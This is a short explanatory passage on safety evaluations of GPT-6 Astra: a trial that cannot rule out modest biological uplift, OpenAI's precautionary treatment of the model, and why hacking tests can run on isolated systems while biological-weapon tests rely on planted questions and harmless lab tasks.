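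The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and its models were more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra. As a precaution, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and says further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. To test hacking, evaluators can let the model attack real software on an isolated system and see whether the attack works. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so evaluators have to combine planted questions with trials on harmless laboratory tasks.
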